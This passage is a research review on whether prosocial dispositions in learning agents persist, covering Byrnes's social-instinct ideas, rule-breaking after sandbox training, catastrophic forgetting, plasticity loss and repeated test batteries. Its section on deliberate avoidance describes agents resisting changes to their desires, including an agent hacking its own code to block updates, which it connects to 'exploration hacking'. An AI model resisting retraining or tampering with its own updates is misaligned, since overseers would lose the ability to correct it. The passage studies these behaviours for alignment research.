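Yoshida and Man could at first supply the partner's energy to the reward function as a number. Evolution could not do this, a difficulty that Byrnes describes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) as a "symbol grounding problem". Innate circuits have to react to a friend in trouble, but the brain represents the friend only as a pattern in a learned world-model, and the genome cannot specify in advance which pattern that will be.

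*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* outlines Byrnes's proposed solution, a learned detector of other people. While crude innate cues, such as a face, a voice or certain kinds of touch, indicate that somebody is there, the detector learns which activity in the world-model goes with people. When the cues are absent, its learning rate drops to zero, but it keeps working, so it also responds when a person only thinks about somebody. Innate social circuits then react to the thought, so thinking about an absent friend's suffering can hurt. One of these is the "compassion / spite circuit", which Byrnes describes in *Social drives 1* and holds responsible for Sympathy Reward.

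Without the pause, every thought of an absent friend would count as a false alarm, because the senses detect nobody there. At a learning rate of 0.1, 20 such thoughts would reduce a detector from full strength to about 12% (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), whereas the pause keeps it at full strength.

Byrnes illustrates the effect with an all-powerful being called Omega. On the first day, Omega offers him a button that would put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away for anyone ever to meet. If he presses it, Omega will prevent 100,000 people from catching HIV. Byrnes would press it. The offers get worse every day, and the tenth day's button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens so that his spouse could have a small bubble tea. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out.

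Byrnes compares this with an AI in training whose reward depends only on outward behaviour. The AI breaks a minor rule without being detected, learns that it benefits from doing so, and moves on to more serious violations. Byrnes faces a similar series of temptations, but he finds the thought of the aliens' suffering unpleasant, so pressing the button would bring a penalty that no outside observer could see. Since no alien is ever present, his detector also has no chance to learn to disregard aliens.

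Byrnes now attributes kindness to the target of the reward rather than to paused updates. The pause can therefore explain at most why his compassion does not wear off when he is alone.

It can also preserve mistakes. If the mere idea of a spider triggers strong fear, the fear seems to confirm that there was something to be afraid of, and the brain doesn't learn that garden spiders are harmless. The fear may survive thousands of encounters, and removing it can take carefully designed exposure therapy. An agent that learned early to fear strangers might stay unfriendly for the same reason.

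In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes also calls the choice between over- and under-sculpting the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". For example, if an agent's gut reactions keep updating, undetected lies may gradually stop feeling wrong. If the reactions stop updating, the agent has no reliable reaction to kinds of dishonesty it first encounters later.

Occasional real contact could ease the dilemma. The person-detector takes its input from the world-model, which keeps changing while the agent is alone. After a long absence, the activity that used to represent a hungry partner may have shifted, but with learning paused, the detector stays fitted to the old activity until the agent meets someone. A meeting provides a new example, and innate cues confirm that somebody is there, so the detector can adjust to the changed world-model.

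The internal reward model in *Value Internalization* is a small working example of a similar arrangement, since it learned only from the caregiver's actual rewards and stayed active afterwards. It could not go stale in this way because its input was the state of the grid, but a more capable agent's reward model might if its input were a changing world-model.

The pessimist and the optimist in the *Notes* disagree about how much social contact people need. The pessimist says that people start behaving badly without it, or when they have unchecked power over others, so good conduct depends on real experiences of winning approval and getting caught. The optimist points to Lee Kuan Yew, who had a great deal of power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed pretty sane and humble. He adds that the need for contact may come from some adjustable feature of the brain, which a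 designer could set differently in a machine. The pessimist doubts this because of the updating dilemma, and they leave the question unresolved. Neither offers any measurements, and one politician's career is too little evidence to settle it.

### Avoiding experiences that would change the agent

An agent can preserve its current desires by avoiding experiences that it predicts would change them and lead it to act in ways it now dislikes. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", where exploration means trying new actions and situations. For example, he has always avoided cigarettes because he does not want to get addicted.

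Suppose the food-sharing agent can visit a valley with plenty of food and no neighbours. The visit itself would be worth 5 to the agent, but it predicts that it would get used to the valley and share 20 fewer meals over the rest of its life. If it currently values each shared meal at 1, the visit's total value is 5 − 20 = −15, so the agent stays at home.

A hoarder that values each stored meal at 1 could move in beside a hungry neighbour whose shelter would be worth 5 to it. But it predicts that it would come to enjoy sharing and give away 20 meals. The move is therefore also worth 5 − 20 = −15, so it avoids the neighbour.

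Both agents judge the future by their current desires, so avoidance protects a bad disposition as effectively as a good one. Byrnes likewise says that deliberate avoidance is always good from the agent's point of view, but that a programmer would welcome it only if the agent already had the right desires. He mentions that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, calls something similar "exploration hacking", but Byrnes finds the term too negative for behaviour that could keep good motives from being corrupted.

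Byrnes expects capable agents to resist changes to their desires by default. His example is a man partway through a years-long nuclear disarmament project who is offered a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. He would turn it down, because the project needs someone who still cares about it. The same reasoning applies to almost any long-term goal.

Byrnes calls this a very strong default, but not inevitable. People distrust brainwashing, and some radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they ever turn conservative. Yet many adults are glad their desires have changed over the decades, though cynics would say they are making the best of something they could not prevent. Even so, an agent's other desires can lead it to accept a change, or even seek one.

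A software agent may also be able to preserve its dispositions in ways that people can't. An advanced agent might hack into its own code to lower its learning rate, or build a tool to inspect updates and cancel them before they take effect. From outside, the resulting stability could look just like the stability produced by a well-chosen reward function.

Avoidance requires an agent that can predict its own learning. The agents in the grid and food-sharing experiments learn policies from reward and have no model of how an experience would change them, so they are poor subjects for testing it. Avoidance fails when the agent's prediction is wrong or when it cannot escape the experience, as when a drought drives it into the valley. It also prevents the agent from finding out whether the valley would have left its generosity intact.

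An agent that stops visiting its partner because foraging is more rewarding also misses experiences, but it hasn't stayed away to protect its desires.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

An agent that feeds its hungry partner 80% of the time at every age could be relying on any of these mechanisms. A researcher has to interfere with the agent or its world to find out which.

| What holds the disposition in place | What the researcher does | Predicted result |
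|---|---|---|
| Internalised reward | Ends the outside reward, and later switches off the internal reward model | Sharing continues without the outside reward, then fades once the internal model is off |
| Built-in stake | Sets the coupling to zero | Sharing fades, and returns if the coupling does |
| Selective updating | Has the agent take a partner's food without penalty, either alone or in the partner's company | Its reluctance to take food weakens only after the takings in company |
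| Deliberate avoidance | Offers the avoided experience with learning switched off | The agent accepts, but refuses while learning is on |

The tests of reward need a plain agent for comparison, one with no internal model and no stake in its partner. How long this agent takes to stop sharing shows how long unlearning takes. If a researcher sets the coupling to zero and stops watching before a plain agent would have stopped sharing, slow unlearning will look like an internalised reward. If the tested agent keeps sharing well beyond that point, it has probably internalised the reward that the coupling used to provide.

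The test of selective updating has to separate reactions from beliefs. A partner that watches calmly while the agent takes its food also shows the agent that it does not mind. The solitary agent should get the same information, perhaps through a signal it has learned to trust. The researcher can then test both agents with a partner that does mind. If only the agent that learned in company has become less reluctant to take the food, the difference probably lies in its reactions. The researcher can also test an agent after a long period of isolation. If its detector has become outdated, the agent should respond poorly to its partner's need at first and improve over the next few meetings, whereas an agent that reads its partner's energy directly should respond properly at once.

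A test for deliberate avoidance requires the agent to know that its learning is off and to believe that it will stay off during the visit. The sharing agent should then enter the valley, because the valley is worth 5 to it instead of −15. An agent that simply dislikes the valley will stay out whether its learning is on or off.

A disposition may also depend on several of these mechanisms at once. For example, someone may feel for others, have internalised a parent's approval, and avoid bad company. Removing one mechanism would then weaken the disposition without ending it, or have no visible effect, so the researcher would have to remove mechanisms in combination as well as one at a time.

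## How much later training reverses a disposition

An agent may have nothing to sustain a disposition except its record of past rewards. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) calculates how long a disposition lasts in that case. The agent first learns a rule of conduct from people who reward it for following the rule. It then trains in a sandbox, an environment where an automatic scorer rewards only finished tasks. Longer training with people delays the point at which the agent breaks the rule more often than not, but it delays the first violation much less.

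Suppose the food-sharing agent's task is to carry food to a storehouse, and it passes a hungry neighbour on the way. It can walk on and complete the task, or hand over the food, as the rule of conduct requires. People never reward it for walking on, but the sandbox scorer counts only stored food, so walking on always earns the higher score in the sandbox.

### A learner that counts

Brennan and colleagues imagine many copies of one agent facing the same situation at the same time. Each round rewards either the task or good conduct, the same one for every copy. Copies that chose the rewarded action reproduce, and the rest disappear.

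If the task pays in 80% of rounds, a single copy does best by always choosing the task. But if every copy does that, the first round in which good conduct pays wipes them all out. When a share *f* of the copies chooses the task, the population's long-run growth depends on

0.8 ln *f* + 0.2 ln(1 − *f*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is largest at *f* = 0.8. Each copy then earns a reward in only 68% of rounds (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but the population grows fastest. The best policy for the population is therefore to choose each action as often as it pays.

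The agent doesn't know these frequencies in advance, so it estimates them by counting. After it moves to the sandbox, its probability of breaking the rule is

violation probability = (*α* + *n*) / (*α* + *β* + *h* + *n*)

An exposure is one meeting with the situation. The agent has had *h* exposures among people, where good conduct always paid, and *n* in the sandbox, where the task always paid. The agent's starting bias takes the form of imaginary past exposures, *α* in favour of the task and *β* in favour of good conduct. (Brennan and colleagues write *h* as *n*_H. It is a plain count, unrelated to the help *h*(*s*, *t*) that measures the strength of a disposition.)

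With *α* = *β* = 1, a newborn agent walks past its neighbour half the time. After 100 exposures among people, that probability falls to 1/102, or about 1%. Each sandbox exposure then adds one to both the numerator and the denominator.

### Reversal and first violation

The disposition reverses when the violation probability reaches one half. Setting the fraction to at least 1/2 and solving for *n* gives

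*n* ≥ *h* + *β* − *α*,

so if the agent started without a bias, it takes exactly *h* sandbox exposures to reverse what it learned from *h* exposures among people.

The first violation is a matter of luck, since even a small probability will produce one eventually. Suppose an evaluator checks one decision at each exposure. With *h* = 10, the agent keeps the rule at the first exposure with probability 11/12, at the second with probability 11/13, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that it has kept the rule throughout, which is 0.92 after one exposure, 0.78 after two, 0.61 after three and 0.45 after four, so a violation by the fourth exposure is more likely than not.

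For large *h* there is a shortcut. The violation probability at the *j*th exposure is about *j*/*h*, and these probabilities add up to about *n*²/(2*h*) over *n* exposures. The chance of no violation is then roughly e^(−*n*²/(2*h*)), which falls to one half at

*n* ≈ √(2*h* ln 2).

The shortcut gives 3.7, 11.8 and 37.2 for the three cases below, and the exact calculation gives 4, 12 and 37.

| Exposures among people (*h*) | Sandbox exposures until reversal | Sandbox exposures until a first violation is likely | Violation probability at that point |
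|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 27% |
| 100 | 100 | 12 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 | 4% |

Giving an agent a hundred times as much early experience delays reversal a hundredfold but delays the first violation only about ninefold. Two researchers watching the same agent could therefore reach opposite conclusions. One who looks for the first violation would report that the disposition had failed when the agent walked past a hungry neighbour at the 37th exposure, although it would still stop 96 times in 100. One who waits for a reversal would report nothing for another 963 exposures, while the agent became steadily less likely to stop.

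If an evaluator checks *M* copies of the agent running at once, at least one violation becomes likely after about √(2*h* ln 2 / *M*) exposures. With *h* = 1,000, this is 4 exposures for 100 copies and 37 for a single copy, although each copy is equally reliable. A researcher will also see lapses earlier by giving one agent 100 test meetings at each checkpoint instead of one, so the age at the first observed lapse depends partly on the amount of testing.

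A designer can delay both the reversal and the first violation by starting the agent with a strong bias towards good conduct. With *β* = 10,000 and 100 exposures among people, reversal takes 10,099 sandbox exposures and a first violation becomes likely after 119. An outright ban on walking past would never be reversed. But the designer may be wrong about the rule. If people do want the food stored in 5% of cases, a population under the ban dies out after 20 exposures on average, and one with a very strong bias learns of the mistake slowly.

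### A learner that forgets

The counting agent gives its oldest experience as much weight as its newest. Brennan and colleagues compare it with an agent that moves its probability *p* of choosing the task a fixed fraction *λ* of the way towards the latest result:

*p* ← (1 − *λ*)*p* + *λ* × (1 if the task paid, 0 if good conduct paid)

This update has the same form as the value update, with the forgetting rate *λ* in place of the learning rate, so the probability of good conduct shrinks in the sandbox just as the value of unrewarded sharing did. An agent with the deepest possible training enters the sandbox with a probability of 1. At *λ* = 0.1, that probability falls to 0.9⁷ = 0.48 after seven exposures, so the disposition has reversed.

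Early training can delay the forgetful agent's reversal only up to a fixed limit. With ten early exposures among people, the agent reverses after five sandbox exposures and probably commits a first violation within three. With unlimited early training, these figures rise only to seven and five. Lowering the forgetting rate to *λ* = 0.01 allows up to 69 exposures before reversal, but the limit still doesn't depend on *h*.

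Many reinforcement learners use a fixed learning rate, so the forgetful agent may better represent their behaviour. Such an agent would stay well behaved only if it kept meeting people who reward good conduct. Forgetting also lets the agent recover just as quickly from a bad start and follow people whose wishes change. But when people reward each action some of the time, its behaviour never settles, whereas the counting agent's does.

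### Small networks, with and without replay

Brennan and colleagues then tested whether neural networks behave like either of these learners. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units. It received two numbers describing a situation, the value of the task and the importance of the rule, and output the probability of choosing the task. People never rewarded the task in 60 of the 144 situations.

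Each network had one of two training targets. Prediction networks learned to predict which action would be rewarded, and they chose the task as often as they predicted it would be rewarded. Reward-seeking networks used REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes an agent more likely to repeat rewarded actions. The researchers trained each type with and without replay, which means storing past experience and training on random samples of it. Networks with full replay sampled from their whole history, and the others used only the newest observation. All networks made the same number of updates.

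The networks trained for 20,000 rounds among people, or about 139 exposures to each situation, and then for 3,000 rounds in the sandbox, or about 21 exposures to each. The table shows how often they broke the rule afterwards in the 60 situations, averaged over five runs.

| Training target | No replay | Full replay |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which action pays | At least 99.9% | 12% |
| Repeat actions that earned a reward | 100% | At most 0.01% |

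With full replay, the prediction network came close to the counting formula's figure of about 13%, and deeper training affected it much as the formula predicts. After 14, 139 and 1,389 exposures among people, reversing the disposition took 15, 129 and 1,197 sandbox exposures, and a first violation became likely after 6, 16 and 48. Without replay, the disposition reversed after a single exposure at every depth, and a tenfold lower learning rate made almost no difference.

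The reward-seeking network with full replay looks perfectly stable, but the experiment may have been too short to show a change. By the end, its stored history held 139 exposures in favour of good conduct for every 21 against, so good conduct was still the better choice. A network that always makes the better choice could behave perfectly until the two counts are nearly equal and then switch abruptly. Brennan and colleagues did not keep this network in the sandbox long enough to test this.

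They found a weakness in the network before the sandbox began. When the task was worth twice as much as in any training situation, the network broke the rule with probability 69%, compared with 9% for the prediction network with full replay. The network behaved flawlessly in familiar situations, so tests at familiar stakes would have missed this weakness.

In another experiment, the agent spent its first 2,000 rounds in the sandbox, or about 14 exposures per situation. Replay slowed recovery from this bad start because it preserves whatever the agent learned first. Without replay, the prediction network's violation rate fell below 10% within about 30 rounds among people. With full replay, the rate was still about 10% after 20,000 such rounds. By the counting formula, reducing it to 1% would take nearly 1,500 exposures per situation.

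### What the model leaves out

The early violations depend on the assumption that the agent matches its choices to the frequency of reward. That is the best policy only if all copies face the same result and a wrong choice leaves no copies. If a copy that refuses a rewarded task instead keeps half its offspring, the best policy is to follow the rule every time until the task seems to be rewarded more than half the time. After 100 exposures among people, an agent with this policy first breaks the rule after more than 100 sandbox exposures, instead of around the 12th. As with the food-sharing agent that always picks the more valuable option, a lack of violations doesn't show that the agent's values have stayed the same.

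The formula also leaves out the effect of training in one situation on behaviour in others. Without replay, the networks changed their behaviour across the 60 situations before most of those situations had come up even once in the new environment. Training that had nothing to do with an agent's partner, such as training at the storehouse, could therefore change how the agent treated its partner at home.

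With only two actions, getting no reward for one implies that the other would have been rewarded. With more actions, an agent that gets no reward for sharing still has to discover which action is rewarded, which could slow the reversal. A more complex agent might also have an internalised reward or a built-in stake in its neighbour, and it could refuse to enter the sandbox. The model includes none of these, nor any way for the agent to deceive or tamper with its evaluator.

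The formula is most useful for predicting how long the plain comparison agent, which has only its memory, should keep its disposition. Brennan and colleagues have proposed testing their predictions on a language model but have not reported running the experiment.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The networks without replay show an extreme form of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier ability as a network learns something new. Learning changes connections that the old ability also relied on, and nothing restores them unless the old situation comes up again.

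*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) examines how later training erases earlier skills in simulated cars. The cars learned four kinds of parking in turn, with 500,000 steps of training for each. The study compared three algorithms. PPO discards its experience after each round of updates, SAC keeps its latest million steps for replay, and Drama learns a world model and trains a PPO agent inside it. PPO and Drama lost most of their skill at the first kind of parking as soon as training on the second began. SAC kept that skill until about step 1.25 million, when newer data had replaced half of its stored experience of the first task, and then lost it too.

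A researcher who stopped at step 1 million would have concluded that SAC does not forget. A researcher could make the same mistake with the food-sharing agent. If its replay buffer still holds early meetings with its partner, the agent is in effect still practising with that partner, and its sharing may fade only once those meetings have left the buffer. A study of persistence therefore has to run well beyond that point.

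When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four tasks at random, all three algorithms did about as well on each task as when they learned it alone, so the networks had room for all four skills and the forgetting came from the order of the data. Occasional meetings with a hungry partner throughout life might therefore protect sharing better than a long period of early practice. The researchers also tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the connections that mattered most for earlier tasks. At best, it reduced PPO's average forgetting of earlier tasks only from 0.90 to 0.76, where 1 is complete forgetting.

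Forgetting can make a disposition look more fragile than it is. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained agents on four small grid tasks in sequence and gave them unlimited replay. Each agent had a world model, a network that estimated value, and a separate actor that chose actions. In all three runs, performance on one earlier task fell to between 0.25 and 0.51 on a scale of 0 to 1. Yet the agents could distinguish success from failure on that task as well as before, and they still assigned high value to its situations.

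Nijjer then froze the world-model and had the actor play out imagined episodes of the forgotten task. The model scored these episodes, and the actor learned to copy the best quarter of them. Its performance recovered to between 0.85 and 0.92 in all three runs without any new experience. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of imagined episodes did not restore the skill in any run. This is a single-author preprint with three runs in very small worlds, but it suggests that an agent could stop feeding its partner while still correctly predicting that feeding it would be rewarding. Very fast relearning would be a sign of this.

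Nijjer also tested the opposite remedy, freezing the actor while the world-model kept learning without replay. Performance on the old task dropped to 0, 0 and 0.07 in the three runs, because the signals the frozen actor received had changed meaning. This result gives some experimental support to Byrnes's similar worry about freezing an agent's values while its concepts keep developing.

Catastrophic forgetting also occurs in larger models. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found it in models that process both images and text, although earlier work had suggested that reinforcement learning largely avoids it. Common training methods penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, but they measure the distance only on the current task, while the forgetting occurs on older ones. Similarly, watching the food-sharing agent only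 while it builds shelters would not show whether it still shares food.

Nobody can yet predict which new skills would weaken an agent's disposition to share. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have not yet measured how forgetting in reinforcement learning depends on the similarity between tasks, though it seems natural to expect that learning to hoard would do more damage than learning to build shelters.

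### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose its ability to learn. As *AltNet* (2025) defines it, a network has lost plasticity if further training improves its performance less effectively than that of a newly initialised network. The precise cause is unknown. Reinforcement learners are especially vulnerable because, as *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) explains, a change in the agent's policy changes the data it learns from, even if the world stays the same.

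An agent that has lost plasticity may keep sharing only because it can no longer learn, so a researcher has to check that it is still learning. One way is to give the old agent and a new one the same unfamiliar puzzle that doesn't involve other agents. If the old agent learns it much more slowly, its steady sharing is weak evidence that sharing would survive further learning.

The same loss could make sharing look fragile. If the partner grows up and shows hunger in a different way, an agent that can still learn will work out the new signal, but one that has lost plasticity may keep responding to the old one and leave its partner hungry. Its test scores would then fall even though its tendency to help was intact.

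An agent may start losing plasticity, the ability to keep learning, early in its simulated lifetime. In simulated walking and running with noisy observations, *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the value-estimating network lost plasticity most sharply at the very start of training. Plasticity loss also tended to reduce performance gradually, whereas unstable value updates could ruin it. A sudden collapse in sharing is therefore more likely to have another cause.

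How much plasticity an agent loses depends on its design and its world. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the loss in PPO depended significantly on how randomly the agent explored. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that most earlier experiments switched tasks abruptly, and shows that networks can keep their plasticity when the world changes gradually. *MEAL* (2025) reports some loss over more than 10 billion steps in agents that learn alongside others, but less than in earlier studies of single agents, and suggests that separate output layers for each task may have helped. Agents in a slowly changing world may therefore lose less plasticity than the older experiments suggest, but a lifetime study would still need the check with the unfamiliar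 puzzle.

Engineers often restore plasticity by periodically resetting parts of the network. A reset could also erase the disposition under study, and it would interrupt the continuous learning that a simulated lifetime requires.

### Sensitive periods

In animals and people, a sensitive or critical period is a limited time early in life when experience has an unusually strong and sometimes irreversible effect. Artificial networks have similar periods. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) found in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* that disrupting early training can permanently damage a network's ability to combine information from different sources. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment on image recognition. Networks that began with flawed training data remained less accurate even after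 160 full passes through good data.

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reproduced much of the critical-period effect in very simple multi-layer networks, and concluded that it depends mainly on the number of layers and the training data. Biological ageing cannot explain critical learning periods in these networks. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier work placed critical periods near the start of training without identifying exactly when they occur.

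If there is a sensitive period for learning to recognise hunger in others, a researcher who keeps an agent alone until late in life could misread its later behaviour. The agent might remain selfish, however often sharing would have benefited it, because it never learned to recognise its partner's hunger well. The researcher could mistake this for a stable selfish disposition. The agent might instead learn to share, but so clumsily that the behaviour breaks down whenever conditions change, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that sharing itself is fragile.

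Early punishment can have lasting effects too. Reinforcement learners tend to fit their earliest experiences too closely, which is known as primacy bias. In experiments on safe exploration, *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) found that agents became more cautious as the limit on dangerous mistakes became stricter. Under the strictest limit, the agent learned to stay still. A food-sharing agent that a stranger robbed early in life might avoid strangers permanently. Because it would never steal from them or fight them, a poorly designed test could score this avoidance as good conduct.

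The experiments on critical periods mostly concern perception, so they do not establish that sharing has a critical period. A researcher could look for one by giving two agents the same experiences in opposite orders. The order makes no difference in the counting model, because its formula uses only the totals. The most recent experiences should have the most influence if the agent forgets, and the earliest if it has a sensitive period. Nolle and colleagues saw signs of both in their parking agents. PPO and Drama forgot earlier tasks regardless of task order, but agents that started with parallel parking, the hardest task, also did worse at the easier kinds of parking they learned afterwards.

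## Behavioural tests repeated at stages of development

A researcher can track a disposition by giving one agent the same behavioural battery, a fixed set of test situations, at many points in its life. But the agent also changes in ways unrelated to its disposition. It learns to recognise hunger, carry food and plan its day, and each of these affects how much it appears to share.

### Stages defined by competence

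The number of training steps is a poor guide to maturity. One agent might learn to recognise hunger after two million steps, and another with the same design but a different random seed after six million. A sharing test at four million steps would compare an agent that can respond to hunger with one that cannot yet recognise it.

Research on children suggests a better measure. Dunfield (2014), in *A construct divided*, identifies three requirements for prosocial behaviour, meaning action intended to benefit others. A child has to recognise that somebody has a problem, work out the cause, and want to solve it. The first two are competences, so a researcher can use them to mark stages of development without assuming anything about motives.

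For the food-sharing agent, the stages could be recognising others, predicting their needs and planning ahead. The entry test for each stage should reward only the agent itself, so that even a completely selfish agent can pass. Suppose that hungry animals in this world head for the nearest food. To test recognition, the researcher shows the agent a hungry neighbour and a full one, and the agent finds food by following the hungry one. To test prediction, the researcher uses two neighbours that look full, and the agent has to pick the one that ate longer ago, because it will set out for food sooner. To test planning, the researcher offers a choice between a small meal and a key to a larger store some way off. The agent enters a stage when it chooses correctly in at least 80 of 100 trials at two successive checkpoints, compared with about 50 if it were guessing.

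An agent can lose a competence through forgetting, so the researcher repeats the entry tests at every checkpoint. Recording each competence separately is also safer than assuming that competences appear in a fixed order. Young children usually start helping others before they start sharing or comforting. However, Dunfield describes an experiment in which children with autism, aged 46 months on average, responded to others' distress and lack of resources but not to their need for practical help.

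The battery should run at fixed intervals of training, so that the researcher can't pick moments that give favourable results, and again whenever the agent enters or loses a stage. Regular testing has precedents. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) saved their agents periodically during training and tested each saved version with unfamiliar partners. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) ran 100 evaluation episodes at regular checkpoints in a coin-collecting game. Their prosocial agents learned more slowly than their selfish ones and collected fewer coins, but eventually learned to leave coins when taking them would hurt the other player. A single early test would probably have shown only that they were bad at the game.

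### What a checkpoint must save

A checkpoint has to include everything that affects what the agent does next. This includes the weights of all its networks, including the world-model and any internal reward model. It also includes the agent's memories, because a copy without them might not recognise its partner. These memories may be stored as written notes, records of past events or the running internal state of a network.

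The checkpoint must also include the agent's bodily state, since a copy that starts hungry will share less than one that starts full. During tests, the researcher overrides the saved energy level and sets it to the same few values at every age.

Other contents matter only if the copy will learn. The parking experiments by Nolle and colleagues suggest that a copy with an empty replay store could forget old skills sooner than the original. The optimiser, which turns errors into weight changes, often keeps running averages of recent changes, and a copy without them starts learning with steps of the wrong size. The researcher also needs the current learning and exploration rates, any statistics the agent uses to rescale its rewards, and the states of the surrounding world and the random-number generator.

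Restarting a life under changed conditions requires the replay store and the optimiser, although a behavioural test does not. If they were not saved, they cannot be recovered later. One precaution is to restart a checkpoint immediately and compare it with the original. If the hardware gives exactly repeatable results, the two should take the same actions.

### Testing a copy with learning switched off

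Testing can change the agent, since 100 unrewarded deliveries could erase the learned value of sharing. The researcher therefore tests a copy with fixed weights and deletes it afterwards.

Testing copies of a simulated agent also removes the effects of test order. Paz, Davidov and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood*, gave every child the tasks in the same order, partly because toddlers have little patience and some tasks were upsetting, so one task could affect the next. Each copy of an agent can start its trial from the same checkpoint, with no memory of the other trials.

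But a short test of a frozen copy can miss changes in an agent that adapts while it acts. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had teams of five language-model agents play the same game for five trials of up to 400 steps each. The models' weights never changed, but each agent wrote down its lessons after a trial and read them in the next. In one game, the agents picked apples in a shared orchard where picked apples regrew only while others remained nearby. Teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard alive much longer than the other teams. Their orchard lasted longest in the second trial and died sooner in later ones. From the third trial on, almost all of the agents noted that holding back did not help them, because the others stripped the trees anyway.

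A researcher who stopped after two trials would have recorded growing restraint. The size of the later decline is uncertain because each model played only three versions of the game, but the agents' notes are consistent with the agents reacting to one another.

The researcher should therefore use three copies of the agent. The first takes single trials, each starting from the saved state. The second takes a long series of trials with its memory active and its weights fixed, and the third takes the same series with learning turned on. If the agent shares in single trials but stops sharing during the series, its sharing depends on how others behave. That dependence is part of its disposition and can also persist or drift.

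### Separate scores for helping, comforting and sharing

Studies of toddlers suggest that combining everything into one prosociality score would hide too much. Dunfield distinguishes three kinds of need. People who cannot reach a goal need practical help, people who lack something need others to share, and people in distress need comfort. The right response depends on the cause. For example, somebody crying from hunger needs food, while somebody too upset to eat needs comfort first.

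Helping, sharing and comforting appear at different ages. According to *Prosocial Behavior in Toddlerhood*, infants begin to help at 8 to 11 months, when they can first move around by themselves. Toddlers start sharing food and toys at around 18 to 24 months, at first only when someone explicitly expresses a wish for them, and begin to comfort others at about two years.

Paz and colleagues followed 151 Israeli children, of whom 138 took part at both 18 and 36 months. At each age, researchers visited the children at home and gave them five tasks: two on helping, two on comforting and one on sharing.

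| Response | Situations at 18 months | Children who responded | Situations at 36 months | Children who responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical help | Dropped pen, lost ball | 72% | Dropped crayons, lost keys | 76% |
| Comforting | Mother hurt, experimenter hurt | 41% | Mother hurt, experimenter sad about a broken doll | 65% |
| Sharing | Experimenter has no snack | 37% | Experimenter has no snack | 72% |

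The percentages for helping and comforting are the shares of children who responded in at least one of the two situations. Helping did not change significantly, while comforting and sharing increased. Averaging the three would have shown a moderate improvement, which would not have accurately described any of them.

Children who were generous in one way were only slightly more likely to be generous in another. The correlations between the three responses at the same age ranged from 0.10 to 0.34. A statistical model with two related underlying tendencies, one for sharing and one for both kinds of help, fitted the children's behaviour well, while a model with a single tendency fitted it poorly. Dunfield reports a sharper division in a study that gave children aged two to four several chances to respond in each way. The children were consistent within each kind of response, but their responses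 to different kinds of need were uncorrelated.

Nobody knows whether helpful behaviour in artificial agents divides in the same way. An agent like Yoshida and Man's, whose reward includes its partner's drive, might develop all its helpful behaviour from that one source, in which case the scores would rise and fall together. Researchers can find out only by keeping the scores separate.

### Six families of tests

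The battery needs to cover harm and cooperation as well as the three responses that psychologists study in toddlers. Each test gives the agent a choice that involves a real sacrifice. The score is based on what the agent does or how its partner fares, never on the agent's own reward.

| Family | Choice offered | Cost to the agent | Score | Control that benefits only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
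| Practical help | Clear a partner's blocked path or keep foraging | Effort and lost foraging time | Share of paths cleared | The block stands between the agent and its own food |
| Comforting | Approach a distressed partner and calm it, or leave | Time near an unpleasant signal | Fall in the partner's distress due to the agent | The same action stops an alarm that disturbs only the agent |
| Costly sharing | Pass on a portion of food or eat it | The meal and the walk | Share of portions passed | The agent delivers food for its own profit |
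| Cooperation in a social dilemma | Clean a shared river or pick apples | Apples missed while cleaning | Amount of river cleaned | The river waters only the agent's private orchard |
| Restraint from harm | Take or leave a coin that costs the partner points | The coin's value | Share of harmful coins left | Taking the coin costs the agent itself more later |
| Treatment of strangers | Any choice above, with an unfamiliar partner | As in the original test | Score with a stranger, and its distance from the score with an old partner | The agent reads a stranger's signals to find its own food |

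In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate, but each agent is tempted to leave the work to others. In the river game, called Clean Up, apples grow only if the water is clean enough. The coin test comes from the game McKee and colleagues used. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. An agent that leaves such a coin gives up 1 point and spares its partner a loss of 2.

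Every test should also have a version in which nobody needs help. Dunfield describes an experiment in which 18- and 24-month-olds saw an adult make the same movements twice, once with an obvious need and once with the need hidden. The children helped and shared only when the need was obvious. The difference in helping between the two versions is *h*, the strength of the disposition.

The same experiment exposed a weakness of this measure. The toddlers' comforting did not differ between the two versions because they hardly comforted anyone. An *h* of zero can mean that an agent treats others the same whether or not they are in need, or that the task is too hard for it.

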